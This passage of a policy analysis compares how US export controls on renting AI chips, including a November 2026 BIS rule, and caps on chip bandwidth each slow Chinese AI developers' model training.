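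Skilled researchers can also compensate for lost throughput by making the training method more efficient. Differences in research skill could therefore close the gap for a developer with capped chips, or leave one with uncapped chips far behind. Funding also affects the gap. Stanford's AI Index, as reported by The Next Web, puts private AI investment at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. But AI companies spend much of their money on computing, so counting both investment and chips would partly count the same difference twice.

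### Losing chips compared with losing bandwidth

The newest US controls target access to chips. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule on data centres outside China that rent computing power to Chinese companies. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using remote computing to get around limits on chip shipments.

The rule took effect on 19 November. As Morrison Foerster explains, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know a data centre will use them to provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. A foreign subsidiary of a Chinese company counts as Chinese. Data centres linked to work as one are counted together, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's work between them. Operators that already provide this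 much computing have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying US companies.

The roughly 760 H100s that the threshold allows would take 146 days to pretrain DeepSeek-V3 if they ran at the speed of DeepSeek's H800s. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that training GPT-5 took about 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, and a run of that size would take the same chips eight years. The rule still allows a Chinese company to rent enough chips for substantial experiments, but not for a frontier run at one site. Training one model across several unconnected sites would require methods that rarely exchange data, which can lower the model's quality.

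Moonshot has been looking for chips of this kind. On 6 November, shortly before the rule appeared, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026) described the company's efforts to rent Nvidia chips in Europe. A hypothetical example shows how much a developer that relies on rented chips could lose.

Suppose the developer rents half of its computing power, releases a major model every six months and spends that whole interval on training. Losing the rented chips would double the interval to a year, while an H800-sized bandwidth cap that caused a 25% slowdown would lengthen it to about seven and a half months.

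The comparison depends on how much the developer rents. If it rented only a fifth of its computing power, losing those chips would lengthen the interval as much as the cap would. The developer may also still be able to rent some chips under the rule. Still, a large effect from losing access would be consistent with Chinese companies' behavior. Moonshot has reportedly been trying to obtain more chips, and the RTX Pro 5500 orders described earlier suggest that other Chinese companies will accept very slow links to get them.

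### The best case for each view

The best argument that bandwidth caps matter is that they make a chip shortage worse. A cap reduces the output of every affected chip, and a developer without spare chips can't make up the loss by buying more. The loss also grows as more computing goes to reinforcement learning and to serving AI agents. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li finds that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while its arithmetic capacity grew only 2.6-fold. Counting operations per second therefore leaves out much of what makes a chip useful for running agents, probably including memory bandwidth.

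A severe cap on memory bandwidth could be as harmful as a large cut in the number of chips. The April 2025 licensing threshold was 1,400 GB/s, compared with the H200's 4,800 GB/s. On work limited purely by memory bandwidth, a chip just under that threshold would take 3.4 times as long as an H200, equivalent to losing 71% of the chips. China can't easily make up the loss itself because, according to 虎嗅网, the supply of fast memory is one of the limits on its domestic chip production.

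The argument that the number of chips matters far more than the bandwidth cap rests on comparing their effects. If a cap cut the throughput of every chip in China by 20%, China's 10% share of the world's computing power would be worth 8%, and the US advantage would grow from about sevenfold to ninefold. On a logarithmic scale, which suits compute that grows by a constant factor each year, the cap would account for a tenth of the combined shortfall and the number of chips for the rest. If the cap cut throughput by 10%, it would account for about 5% of the shortfall.

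Engineers can also recover part of the speed that a cap removes, as DeepSeek did, but better software doesn't close a gap in chip numbers because it helps developers with many chips just as much as those with few. The quantity argument is much stronger for pretraining on chips with the H800's cap. The bandwidth argument is strongest when memory speed is cut deeply and a company spends most of its computing on reinforcement learning and serving. No published test measures how much such a cut would delay a model's release.
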